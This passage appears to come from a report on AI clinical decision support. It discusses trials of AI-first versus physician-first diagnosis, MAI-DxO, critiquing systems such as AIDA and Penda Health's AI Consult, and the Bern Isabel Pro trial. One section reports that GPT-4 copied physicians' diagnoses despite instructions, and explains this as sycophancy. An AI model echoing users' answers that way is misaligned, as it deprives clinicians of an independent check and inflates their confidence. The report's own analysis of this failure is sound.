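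In the AI-second group, scores rose in 52 of 146 cases after the physician consulted the AI and fell in 12, or 8%. Eleven of the 12 fell by a single point, while 29 of the 52 rose by at least two. In total, physicians gained 102 points and lost 13. The 8% is close to the rates of negative consultations in older studies, but a lower score here could mean either a wrong diagnosis or a worse next step. Some of the 12 scores might have fallen even without the AI.

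Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to the collaborative design, because the AI alone scored about the same in both. But physicians in the new trial may have done better simply because the procedure called for giving the AI the whole vignette and produced a full analysis every time. In the earlier trial, physicians decided what to ask GPT-4 and how much of the case to give it. No group in the new trial received the full analysis without the synthesis, so the trial cannot show whether the synthesis helped.

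### Why seeing the AI first may have helped

The AI-first group's better decisions are only weak evidence against deciding first, because the AI's advice was mostly good and anchoring on good advice improves a physician's score. The researchers planted no errors, so they could not measure whether deciding first protects physicians from bad advice. With misleading advice, the AI-first group might have done worse, as the student teachers did.

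Physicians in the AI-second group may have held on to their own answers when the AI's were better, but they did not ignore the AI. Fourteen of the 43 wrote nothing to it beyond the required text, yet all 14 changed some of their answers after reading its analysis.

Technical problems and departures from the instructions could also have hurt this group's performance. The system failed to display the synthesis in about 10% of the group's cases. Six physicians in the group did not follow the instructions, for example by pasting in the vignette without their answers, while everyone in the AI-first group followed them. The AI-second physicians may also have received less useful advice because the AI had read their answers before giving its own.

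### When the AI anchors on the physician

Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's. They saw signs that it had not, so they sampled 29 cases from each group, drawn from two of the vignettes. In the AI-second cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. To estimate the overlap expected without influence, they compared the same physicians' diagnoses with lists from the AI-first group, where the AI had seen only the vignette. Those lists contained all three diagnoses 3% of the time.

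That is 14 cases compared with one. The sample is small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The pattern was weaker for the AI's next steps, with complete overlap in 52% of AI-second cases and 24% of AI-first cases.

The instruction probably failed because a language model generates each word from all the text in the conversation. A physician's diagnosis in that text can affect the answer even if the model is told to disregard it for now. Language models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. One cause is training that rewards the answers people rate highly, since people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

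An AI list that includes all the physician's diagnoses is not necessarily bad, since it had room for two more diagnoses. But if the AI copies the physician, their agreement is much weaker evidence that a diagnosis is correct. Suppose that a physician is right in 75% of cases and an AI in 85%, that their errors are independent, and that when both are wrong they name the same wrong diagnosis one time in five. The second column shows the results if the AI instead copies the physician's diagnosis in half of all cases.

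| | Independent AI | AI copies in half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physician and AI agree | 65% of cases | 82% of cases |
| Their shared diagnosis is right | 99% of the time | 84% of the time |
| AI is right when the physician is wrong | 85% of the time | 43% of the time |

The AI's answer matches the physician's more often, but she has less reason to be reassured when it does. She also loses half the chances to have a mistake corrected. In the trial, 97% of the AI-second group agreed that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their lists of diagnoses. Some of that confidence may have come from seeing their own ideas repeated.

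### Keeping both opinions independent

To keep the AI's opinion independent, the software has to keep the physician's answer out of the text that the model receives. A hospital could arrange this in four steps:

1. The software sends the patient's information to the AI and stores its answer without displaying it.
2. The physician records a diagnosis, the main alternatives and the next steps. The software saves this version permanently.
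3. The software displays both answers and lists where they agree and disagree, with the evidence on each point.
4. The physician gives a final answer.

The AI can answer first, with its answer hidden until the physician has answered, so that neither can anchor on the other. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement, but comparing it with an AI-first group would help to explain their result. If their AI-first group did better because the AI copied the physicians' answers in the AI-second group, the AI-first group's lead should shrink or disappear in the new comparison. If it did better because physicians in the AI-second group defended their first answers, the lead should remain.

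The comparison in the third step could bring the bias back, because the model may favour a diagnosis that is identified as the physician's. To prevent this, the software could label the two answers A and B until the critique is finished. It could also run the AI several times on the same case. GPT-4 sometimes gave different physicians different diagnoses for the same vignette. This inconsistency is a weakness in a medical tool, but it is also useful, since a diagnosis that appears in only one run out of five deserves more doubt.

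Independence is harder to achieve with real patients than with vignettes. A patient's record contains the physician's notes, and even her test orders reveal what she suspects. An AI that sees an order for myasthenia gravis antibodies can easily guess the diagnosis she has in mind. The hospital could run the AI on the data available at admission, before anyone has written down an opinion, but the AI would then have less information.

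Deciding first also takes time. The AI-second group spent an average of 688 seconds on each case and the AI-first group 631, but the difference was not statistically significant. Excluding the six physicians who had departed from the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds, which was significant. An extra minute and a half is easier to justify for a difficult case than for a routine one, so a hospital could require an independent answer only for difficult cases and a random sample of the others. The random sample would let it monitor how well its physicians diagnose without help.

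### A system that outperforms physicians

If an AI is far more accurate than the physician, protecting her independent judgement may seem pointless, because she should simply follow the AI. The best recent support for this view comes from the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which Microsoft AI presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) alongside a paper in *Science* on 22 October.

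Most medical AI systems receive all of a patient's information at once and produce a diagnosis, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). MAI-DxO instead decides what to ask and which tests to order, and revises its ideas as the results arrive. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the system, one language model plays five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second picks tests that would distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for signs of anchoring. The fourth keeps costs down, and the fifth checks for mistakes.

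Each simulated case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the physician or the AI asks for it. If someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, this model makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test wouldn't help. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if any difference wouldn't much change the patient's care.

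The table gives the results from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| Correct diagnoses | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% with reference works, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The complex cases overstate the AI's advantage, because the journal publishes unusually hard cases and a general physician would normally send such patients to a specialist. The study compared MAI-DxO with individual physicians and included no specialist teams. But the emergency cases were more typical, and the gap on those was still 33 points.

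Another study, published in Science in April 2026, used the records of real emergency patients in Boston and assessed diagnoses at three moments between arrival and admission to hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%. The AI's lead was much smaller than in the earlier study.

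These results make it hard to argue that the answer of a physician working alone from the same written information should take precedence over the AI's. They are weaker evidence about care on a ward. In the simulation, every question got a clear and truthful reply, but a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly, and someone has to notice physical signs before an AI can consider them. The simulation also did not measure treatment or patients' health.

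The Microsoft study also did not test physicians who could see MAI-DxO's answers, so nobody knows how many of MAI-DxO's errors they would have caught. The company plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. Keeping the assessments separate lets the researchers see whether MAI-DxO and the physicians fail on different patients.

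### When a human check adds accuracy

A physician who reviews an AI's diagnoses can correct wrong ones, but she can also replace right ones with wrong ones. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong diagnoses that she corrects, and *s* the share of its right diagnoses that she spoils. Her review adds accuracy only if

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *s*.

The more accurate the AI, the more selective the physician has to be. If the AI is right in 67% of cases, *c* must be at least twice *s*. At 83%, *c* must be almost five times *s*, and at 95%, 19 times.

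In 100 complex cases like those in the Microsoft study, the AI would get 17 wrong. A physician who would get 36% of the cases right on her own might correct six of those 17, if her errors are unrelated to the AI's. If she also replaces 5% of the AI's 83 right answers with wrong ones, or about four, accuracy rises from 83% to 85%. If she replaces 15%, or about 12, it falls to 77%. If she always chose her own diagnosis over the AI's, accuracy would fall to 36%.

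Both shares depend on why the physician overrules the AI. If she has examined the patient, she may have information that the AI lacks. She can also catch factual errors without being the better diagnostician. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's output listed a fever, and a physician replied that the vignette did not report one. The patient's temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 100.4°F (38°C), and the AI's reply accepted the correction. Such corrections raise *c* with little risk of raising *s*.

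A physician who overrules the AI because another diagnosis feels more likely takes a much greater risk when both have the same information and the AI has the better record on such cases. The four zones that Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu propose reflect the same reasoning. A hospital could ask physicians which finding led them to overrule the AI, then compare their decisions with the eventual diagnoses to see which kinds of reasons tend to be right.

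Another approach is to divide cases between the AI and the physician instead of having a physician check every one. Everett and colleagues describe research on detecting the spread of breast cancer to lymph nodes, in which researchers measured where pathologists tended to make mistakes, then trained a model to be most accurate on those cases and to learn when to refer a case to a pathologist. This avoids many of the reviews in which a physician is more likely to introduce an error than to correct one, but it works only if the system can identify which cases would benefit from a physician's review.

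Any such division has to change as models improve. The physician who corrected 36% of the AI's errors and changed 5% of its right answers to wrong ones was two percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, which was right in 83% of cases. At the same rates, she would be almost a point less accurate than an AI that was right in 90% of cases.

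## Critiquing: systems that check the clinician's own decision

A critiquing system checks a decision that the clinician has already drafted. The software compares the draft with the patient's data and a set of rules, and comments only where it finds a problem. The clinician then revises the draft or leaves it alone. This reverses the roles in AI diagnosis, where a physician reviews the AI's diagnoses and has to catch its errors. Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, contrasts critiquing with software that independently suggests a solution. Critiquing is a widening aid because the clinician has already formed a judgement when the comment appears.

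### Comparing a draft with data and rules

*Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006) explains how physicians' complaints led to an early critiquing system. Physicians disliked having to override the recommendations of ONCOCIN, a cancer treatment program, sometimes when their own plans differed only slightly. The designers therefore had physicians enter a plan first, and the program commented only if the difference was large enough to matter.

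ONCOCIN worked out its own treatment plan and compared it with the clinician's. When a patient could have several good but very different treatments, a program that works this way may criticise a sound plan just for being different. Users may also start to make their plans resemble the program's. A program can instead check the clinician's plan against rules without producing its own, much as a spelling checker finds a misspelt word without being able to write the sentence. It can do this even if its rules cover only part of the subject, although Irandoust doubts that partial knowledge is enough for medical diagnosis.

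Designers of critiquing systems also have to decide when the comments appear. *Embedding Computer-Based Critics* describes a study of design software in which users had to ask for a critique. They often asked only when they thought they had finished, and by then changes took a lot of work. A program that comments unasked catches problems earlier, but it also interrupts people's thinking.

### The blood-bank experiment

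Before a transfusion, a laboratory technologist checks the patient's blood for antibodies that would attack the donor's blood cells. Fewer than a tenth of people have an unusual antibody, but there are more than 400 possible ones, according to *Computers to aid blood typing*. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with test cells that carry known markers. A reaction suggests an antibody to one of the markers on that cell, while no reaction helps rule antibodies out. If the technologist misses an antibody, the patient may receive blood that triggers a dangerous reaction.

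Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues at Ohio State University built the Antibody Identification Assistant (AIDA) to monitor this work. It watched for four kinds of error:

- The technologist ruled out an antibody wrongly, or failed to rule out one that the data excluded.
- The technologist skipped part of the standard procedure, such as using independent evidence to rule out the remaining antibodies.
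- The answer did not fit the pattern of reactions or left some of them unexplained.
- The answer was very unlikely for that patient. For example, an antibody called anti-E rarely occurs alone in someone with Rh-negative blood.

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared technologists who used the system with a control group without decision support. Both groups solved four cases, and the technologists with AIDA misdiagnosed significantly fewer. According to the team's fuller 1999 report, AIDA eliminated misdiagnosis in three of the four cases. In the other case, which AIDA's knowledge did not fully cover, its users still tended to do better than the control group, though not significantly.

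The result for that case is encouraging because people often miss a brittle system's mistakes, as some pilots did with the poor suggested route. Guerlain and colleagues suggest that people who have done the task themselves have a basis for judging the computer's comments. But the control group had no computer help, so the comparison cannot show that critiquing is safer than having the computer do the work.

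The team had tested this in a pilot study with 32 certified technologists. For some, the computer completed parts of the analysis on request, and for others it critiqued their own work. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* reports 29% more errors with the design that completed parts of the analysis. According to Irandoust, the increase occurred in a case that the computer's knowledge did not cover, and the two designs did not differ significantly in the other cases. With only 32 technologists, a few people could account for the increase.

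Technologists at every skill level did worse with the automated design in that case, probably for different reasons. Some did not know enough to recognise that the computer's strategy was unsuitable. Others knew enough but may have relied on the computer too much, or misjudged what knowledge was built into it because it had not commented on their work.

### AI Consult

Rules work well for a laboratory task with a limited set of steps, but a primary care clinic sees almost every kind of illness. At Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, clinical officers with three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice provide most of the care. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added rule-based reminders to its electronic records. Adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other efforts to improve quality, but the rules covered only some common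 conditions.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda then turned to a language model. Penda introduced the first version of the new system, AI Consult, in February 2024. It commented only when an officer clicked a button. Officers used it in about 60% of visits and often didn't follow correct advice.

Penda's own staff audited 100 of this version's responses and judged none of them unsafe. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 100 responses would be about one in 3,000, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards, or the advice changed between the reviews. In 62% of the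 visits the panel reviewed, clinicians did not change their records after seeing the advice.

Penda rebuilt AI Consult in January 2025 to run automatically. Whenever an officer finishes typing in one of five fields (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

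- **Green:** A tick shows that the model found no concerns.
- **Yellow:** A bell signals a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore.
- **Red:** A pop-up describes a serious concern, and the officer has to acknowledge it before continuing.

Penda had first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The developers also had to adjust what triggered a red alert, mainly by giving the model examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, still trigger one, but the developers relaxed the standard for a complete medical history because it had produced too many pop-ups.

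OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an officer who diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult pointed out the anaemia and recommended looking for its cause, for example with iron tests. The officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses, but the published record shows no iron test. Iron deficiency is a common cause of anaemia, so the officer may well have been right, but seems to have settled on that cause without investigating as AI Consult had recommended.

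### Getting clinicians to act on the alerts

Half of the officers in each clinic, chosen at random, received the automatic version in January 2025. For the others, the software ran without showing its alerts, so that Penda could see which ones they would have received. During the first month, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so seeing the alerts had made little difference.

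One technical cause was that the system slowed down when many officers used it at once, so Penda rewrote it to respond in under three seconds on average. Some officers also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, which was too late for a comment to help. Penda coached them to write during the visit. In each clinic, respected colleagues showed how they used the system, and teaching sessions included real alerts that had improved a patient's care. Officers also received their rate of unresolved alerts and their rank among their peers.

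The rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20% among officers who could see them and stayed near 40% in the comparison group. The officers' first drafts also improved. The share of visits in which the first check of any field came back red fell from 45% to 35%, but stayed at 45–50% in the comparison group. This is evidence against the worry that officers would draft carelessly and wait for corrections, although part of the improvement may have come from learning to word records so that they did not trigger alerts.

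Penda's measure gives an officer a worse score for correctly rejecting a wrong alert. Among the tenth of officers with the lowest rates, the share of visits left unresolved fell from about 20% to zero, and some of these officers may have complied with alerts they should have questioned. An officer can also clear some alerts by adding to the record without changing the patient's care. A campaign against under-reliance can therefore encourage over-reliance, unless someone also checks whether the officers' rejections were sound.

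### The 2025 study

Korom and colleagues analysed 39,849 visits to 15 clinics to compare the quality of care. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about AI Consult, rated the records from a random sample of 5,666 of them. The results cover the period after the coaching began. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

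| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Visits with an error, without AI Consult | Visits with an error, with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22% to 41%) | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 57% | 49% |

AI Consult prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14. But the raters still found a treatment error in almost half of the visits with it. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because when two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance.

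During the first month, the reductions were 6% for diagnostic errors and 4% for treatment errors, and neither was statistically significant. The coaching probably explains part of the later improvement, but the software also became faster and more reliable. Both sets of figures have wide uncertainty.

The raters judged written records, and officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes (about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study), which can make the same care look better. The researchers also had two OpenAI models rate the records, and GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have given higher ratings because officers had written their notes in response to another language model.

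Officers with AI Consult also spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. Their patients did not report significantly better results. In phone calls about eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. Only about two in five patients answered the call. OpenAI funded the study, and staff from OpenAI and Penda wrote most of the paper. The obvious next step was an independent test with better follow-up.

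### The 2026 trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report such a trial, funded by the Gates Foundation. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Penda's 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51). The officers treated 9,691 patients in the trial between April and July 2025. Research staff who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days.

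The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

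The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without it, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 with it and 585 without. If clinics with sicker patients happened to have more officers with AI Consult, the raw failure rate would be higher in the AI Consult group even if the tool helped patients at every clinic. The table shows this with an invented example of two clinics.

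| Treatment failures | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics together | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

In this example, AI Consult lowers the failure rate by a fifth in each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with it because most patients treated with it were at the clinic with the sicker patients. The adjusted analysis accounts for where and by whom each patient was treated, so it is the fairer comparison. The paper does not give failure rates for each clinic, so readers cannot check how much the mix of clinics mattered.

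The adjusted result still does not establish a benefit, because it is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but they are not independent, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI Consult group and 29 in the other. There were so few failures that even these small losses could have affected the result.

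Fourteen patients with AI Consult and 17 without it died or were hospitalised, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the software. The trial was far too small to rule out rare harm.

### Why better plans may not change outcomes

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits in the trial. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan, both statistically significant differences. Patients' outcomes did not clearly improve.

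The records may have improved more than the care, because officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into their notes. The panel may therefore have been partly grading the model's writing. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in more specific measures, such as correct antibiotic use in patients with fever, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or referrals of malnourished children. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but they do not show the broad improvement that the ratings suggest.

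Many patients would also have recovered whatever the officer decided. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says that much of primary care concerns conditions that get better by themselves. If a third of treatment failures resulted from officers' decisions and AI Consult prevented 13% of those, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.9%, or one fewer failure per 1,000 patients. The trial was designed to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

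Some benefits take longer than 14 days to appear. Treating high blood pressure may prevent a stroke years later, and avoiding an unnecessary antibiotic helps slow the spread of resistant bacteria. Average spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with AI Consult, more than the $0.04 that the language model cost.

Good care can even look like failure. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicines. Patients may judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they expected. If a patient with a cold correctly receives no antibiotic and comes back still coughing, researchers running a trial may count the visit as a treatment failure.

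### What officers did with the red alerts

AI Consult also can't improve care if officers don't act on its advice. The family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged whether the advice was sound and whether the officer had followed it.

| Reviewers' rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
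| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| All alerts | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

The reviewers rated about 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 19.5% of all alerts. The reviewers considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. This is strong evidence of under-reliance in ordinary care, though the 71.6% includes more than complete rejections. Of the 716 unjustified decisions, officers rejected the advice completely in 214, followed part of it in 487, and followed all of it when they should not have in 15.

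Officers may sometimes have been right to follow only part of the advice. They partly followed 70% of the advice rated mostly safe, compared with 47% of the advice rated definitely safe, so they may have left out the weaker parts of the mostly safe advice. They may also have had unrecorded reasons, such as a patient who could not afford a test. In the 2025 survey, officers asked for recommendations that took account of the medicines available locally. One complained that AI Consult gave a red alert for prescribing injections even when the notes recorded that the patient vomited everything.

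Officers rejected 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the safe advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, although only 42 alerts contained unsafe advice. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that research on automation bias neglects cases in which the AI is right and the person disagrees. These figures support that argument. If officers had fully followed every alert, they would have acted on 738 more pieces of safe advice and 33 more pieces of unsafe advice, or about 22 to one.

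A clinic might reasonably conclude that officers should follow a red alert unless they can name a reason not to. The ratio does not justify obeying every alert, because the harm from one dangerous recommendation can outweigh the benefit of many minor corrections. The ratio also applies only to red alerts, which AI Consult reserves for the most serious concerns.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after seeing many of them. AI Consult produced about 155,000 responses in about 20,600 visits during the 2025 study, or seven to eight per visit. Most were green or yellow, but 35–45% of visits began with at least one red alert. At that rate, an officer who sees 30 patients a day would get red alerts for 11 to 14 of them. By comparison, the safety net in Germany's mammography programme issued warnings on 1.5% of examinations.

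Adding useful alerts can make a system less safe. Suppose an officer receives 10 alerts a week about serious problems and acts on eight. The clinic then adds 30 alerts about minor problems. The officer now has less patience for each alert and acts on only half of them, serious and minor alike. The total acted on rises from eight to 20, but only five of those concern serious problems. AI Consult's yellow bell is meant to avoid this by flagging minor concerns without interrupting the officer.

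False alarms, often blamed for alert fatigue, do not explain it well in the trial, since reviewers considered only 4% of the red alerts unsafe or inappropriate. Correct alerts can also be tiring if they are frequent or concern things the officer cannot change. Fatigue does not explain everything, because officers in the 2025 study ignored many alerts from the start and responded to more of them after coaching, when fatigue should have been building up. OpenAI reports that the officers had not at first realised how important the red alerts were.

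Researchers could measure alert fatigue directly by randomly varying the number of yellow and red alerts and testing whether officers respond less often to equally serious alerts when they receive more of them. If a clinic mistakes other causes for fatigue, it may raise the threshold for alerts and lose valuable warnings when it needed to make the alerts faster or explain them better.

### When the system stays silent

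A critiquing system can comment only on problems it detects. Korom and colleagues checked how often the raters found errors in visits where the final response was green, yellow or red.

| Type of error | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 14.5% | 22.7% | 33.3% |
| Tests | 30.7% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Diagnosis | 20.5% | 35.3% | 46.2% |
| Treatment | 33.6% | 54.0% | 68.1% |

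The colours gave useful information about diagnosis and treatment, but not about tests. The raters found an error in a third of the treatment plans that had a green tick.

Penda added the tick because officers were waiting to see whether an alert was coming. The tick saves time, but it may lead officers to treat the absence of an alert as approval, as radiologists seem to have done with unmarked mammograms and hospital clinicians may have done with withheld predictions.

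In OpenAI's example of the patient with anaemia, the record also contained a negative test for streptococcus, a common bacterial cause of sore throats. The published comment covers only the anaemia, and the diagnosis of bacterial tonsillitis stayed in the record. The negative test was a reason to reconsider that diagnosis, although it did not rule out every bacterial infection. A comment on one problem may make others easier to miss, because the officer can fix that problem and feel that the record is complete.

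Penda's safety reports show both kinds of failure. Seven reports in the 2025 study concerned patients of officers with AI Consult. In three of them, it gave warnings that might have prevented or reduced the harm if the officer had seen and followed them. One of these patients was an infant who died during the first month, when red alerts did not always display. In three others, it failed to warn about a child's misdiagnosed stomach ulcer, a medicine that was unsafe in early pregnancy and a positive test that the officer had overlooked.

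The remaining report involved missing information. AI Consult uses only what the officer has entered, so it cannot flag a symptom the officer never asked about or an examination finding the officer missed. It can prompt the officer to complete the record, but it may not flag a mistaken account of the illness if the notes are consistent.

Penda's invisible version of AI Consult could help test whether green ticks make officers less careful. Researchers could take visits where the first response to a diagnosis was green, then compare how many errors remained in the final diagnoses of officers who saw the tick and those who did not. A higher error rate among those who saw it would suggest that they had taken it as approval. But these officers would also have seen AI Consult's earlier comments on the history and tests, which could affect the comparison. Penda could avoid this problem by randomly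 hiding some of the ticks on diagnoses from officers who normally see them.

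## Lists of alternatives: emergency diagnosis and treatment choice

A differential-diagnosis generator lists several conditions that could explain the patient's findings, whatever the clinician already thinks, whereas a critiquing system comments only if it finds a problem in the clinician's draft. Showing several possibilities instead of one is the most direct way for a decision aid to widen a clinician's judgement.

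Such a list is mainly meant to prevent premature closure, which means stopping the search at the first plausible diagnosis. *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that physicians think of possible diagnoses early in an encounter, and that these first ideas strongly affect which information they collect and how they interpret it. A physician who immediately thinks of a stomach infection may never ask the question that would have pointed to appendicitis.

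### From findings to a ranked list

The user of a differential diagnosis generator enters the patient's age, sex and symptoms, and the program returns diseases that fit them. Isabel, a commercial generator, accepts a few symptoms in ordinary words and marks the diagnoses that a physician should not miss. Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021), in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, note that no technical description of Isabel's method is public.

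In principle, a generator can rank diseases by multiplying how common each disease is among similar patients by how often it causes the findings entered. Suppose that of 1,000 adults with abdominal pain and fever, 300 have a stomach infection, 50 have appendicitis and five have Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. The pain has moved to the lower right of the abdomen in 15 of the patients with a stomach infection (5%), 25 of those with appendicitis (50%) and one of those with Crohn's disease (20%). The generator would therefore rank appendicitis first for a patient with this pain, although stomach infections are six times as common overall.

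### The Bern trial

A team led from Bern University Hospital tested Isabel Pro in four Swiss emergency departments between June 2022 and June 2023. The 1,204 patients had abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague complaints such as weakness. The researchers chose these problems because many diseases can cause them, so a list seemed most likely to help.

Each department alternated between periods with and without the software, in one of two randomly assigned orders. When the software was in use, a nurse entered the patient's details and main symptom. A resident physician then examined the patient, added the relevant findings and saw the list before deciding on further tests. If necessary, nurses reminded physicians at least twice to use the software.

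The researchers recorded a "diagnostic quality risk" if, within 14 days, the patient died, needed unscheduled medical care or received a different diagnosis. An unexpected move to intensive care within 24 hours also counted. The staff who assessed these outcomes did not know which patients' physicians had used the software.

| | With Isabel Pro | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic quality risk | 18% | 18% |
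| Different diagnosis within 14 days | 7% | 9% |
| Unscheduled care within 7 days | 10% | 7% |
| Unscheduled care within 14 days | 12% | 11% |
| CT scan | 40% | 38% |
| No alternative diagnosis recorded at discharge | 79% | 78% |

The adjusted odds ratio for the main outcome was 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.30). The interval is compatible with either a fall in the risk from 18% to about 14% or a rise to about 23%. Only the difference in unscheduled care within seven days was statistically significant, and it had almost disappeared by day 14. With so many outcomes, one such result could easily be due to chance.

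Among women, 7% later received a different diagnosis when physicians had used the software, compared with 13% when they had not. Men showed no such benefit. Hautz and colleagues had planned this comparison but treat the result as a hypothesis for further research.

The researchers also lost contact with more patients in the group without the software (60 compared with 36), and counted lost patients as having had no problem unless records showed otherwise. If a fifth of the lost patients had a problem, the rates would be about 19% with the software and 20% without it, so counting them this way does not hide a large benefit.

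The University of Bern's title, *AI cannot prevent misdiagnoses*, is broader than the trial supports. The trial tested only one product, and Hautz and colleagues accept that newer forms of support might have different effects.

### Why the list made no measurable difference

Low use does not explain the aid's failure here, because physicians skipped the software for only 40 of the 559 patients, and leaving those patients out did not change the conclusion. Voluntary use can be far lower. *A Novel Use of an Electronic Differential Diagnosis Generator* describes a hospital near Detroit that offered Isabel to all its emergency clinicians. They used it for 107 patients in six months, according to slides from Isabel Healthcare (2022). The department received about 110,000 visits a year, so they used it for roughly one patient in 500.

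Physicians who have to open a list may still pay it little attention. In the Bern trial, physicians who had seen an alternative diagnosis were no more likely to record one at discharge. This suggests that the list did not widen their final judgement, although tests may have ruled out some of the alternatives by then.

Many suggestions may also have been unnecessary. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* tested Isabel with 76 doctors and medical students on simulated cases. The participants added an important diagnosis after seeing Isabel's list in only 12.5% of their attempts. In Bern, every resident also discussed the patient with a senior emergency physician, who could suggest diagnoses the resident had missed.

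The quality of the lists is harder to judge. Hautz and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Isabel's suggestions had a pooled accuracy of 89%. But *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases* found that Isabel and another generator identified the expert's diagnosis in only about half of cases. The Bern paper does not report how often the lists contained the diagnosis that patients had after 14 days, so readers cannot tell whether physicians overlooked good suggestions or never received them.

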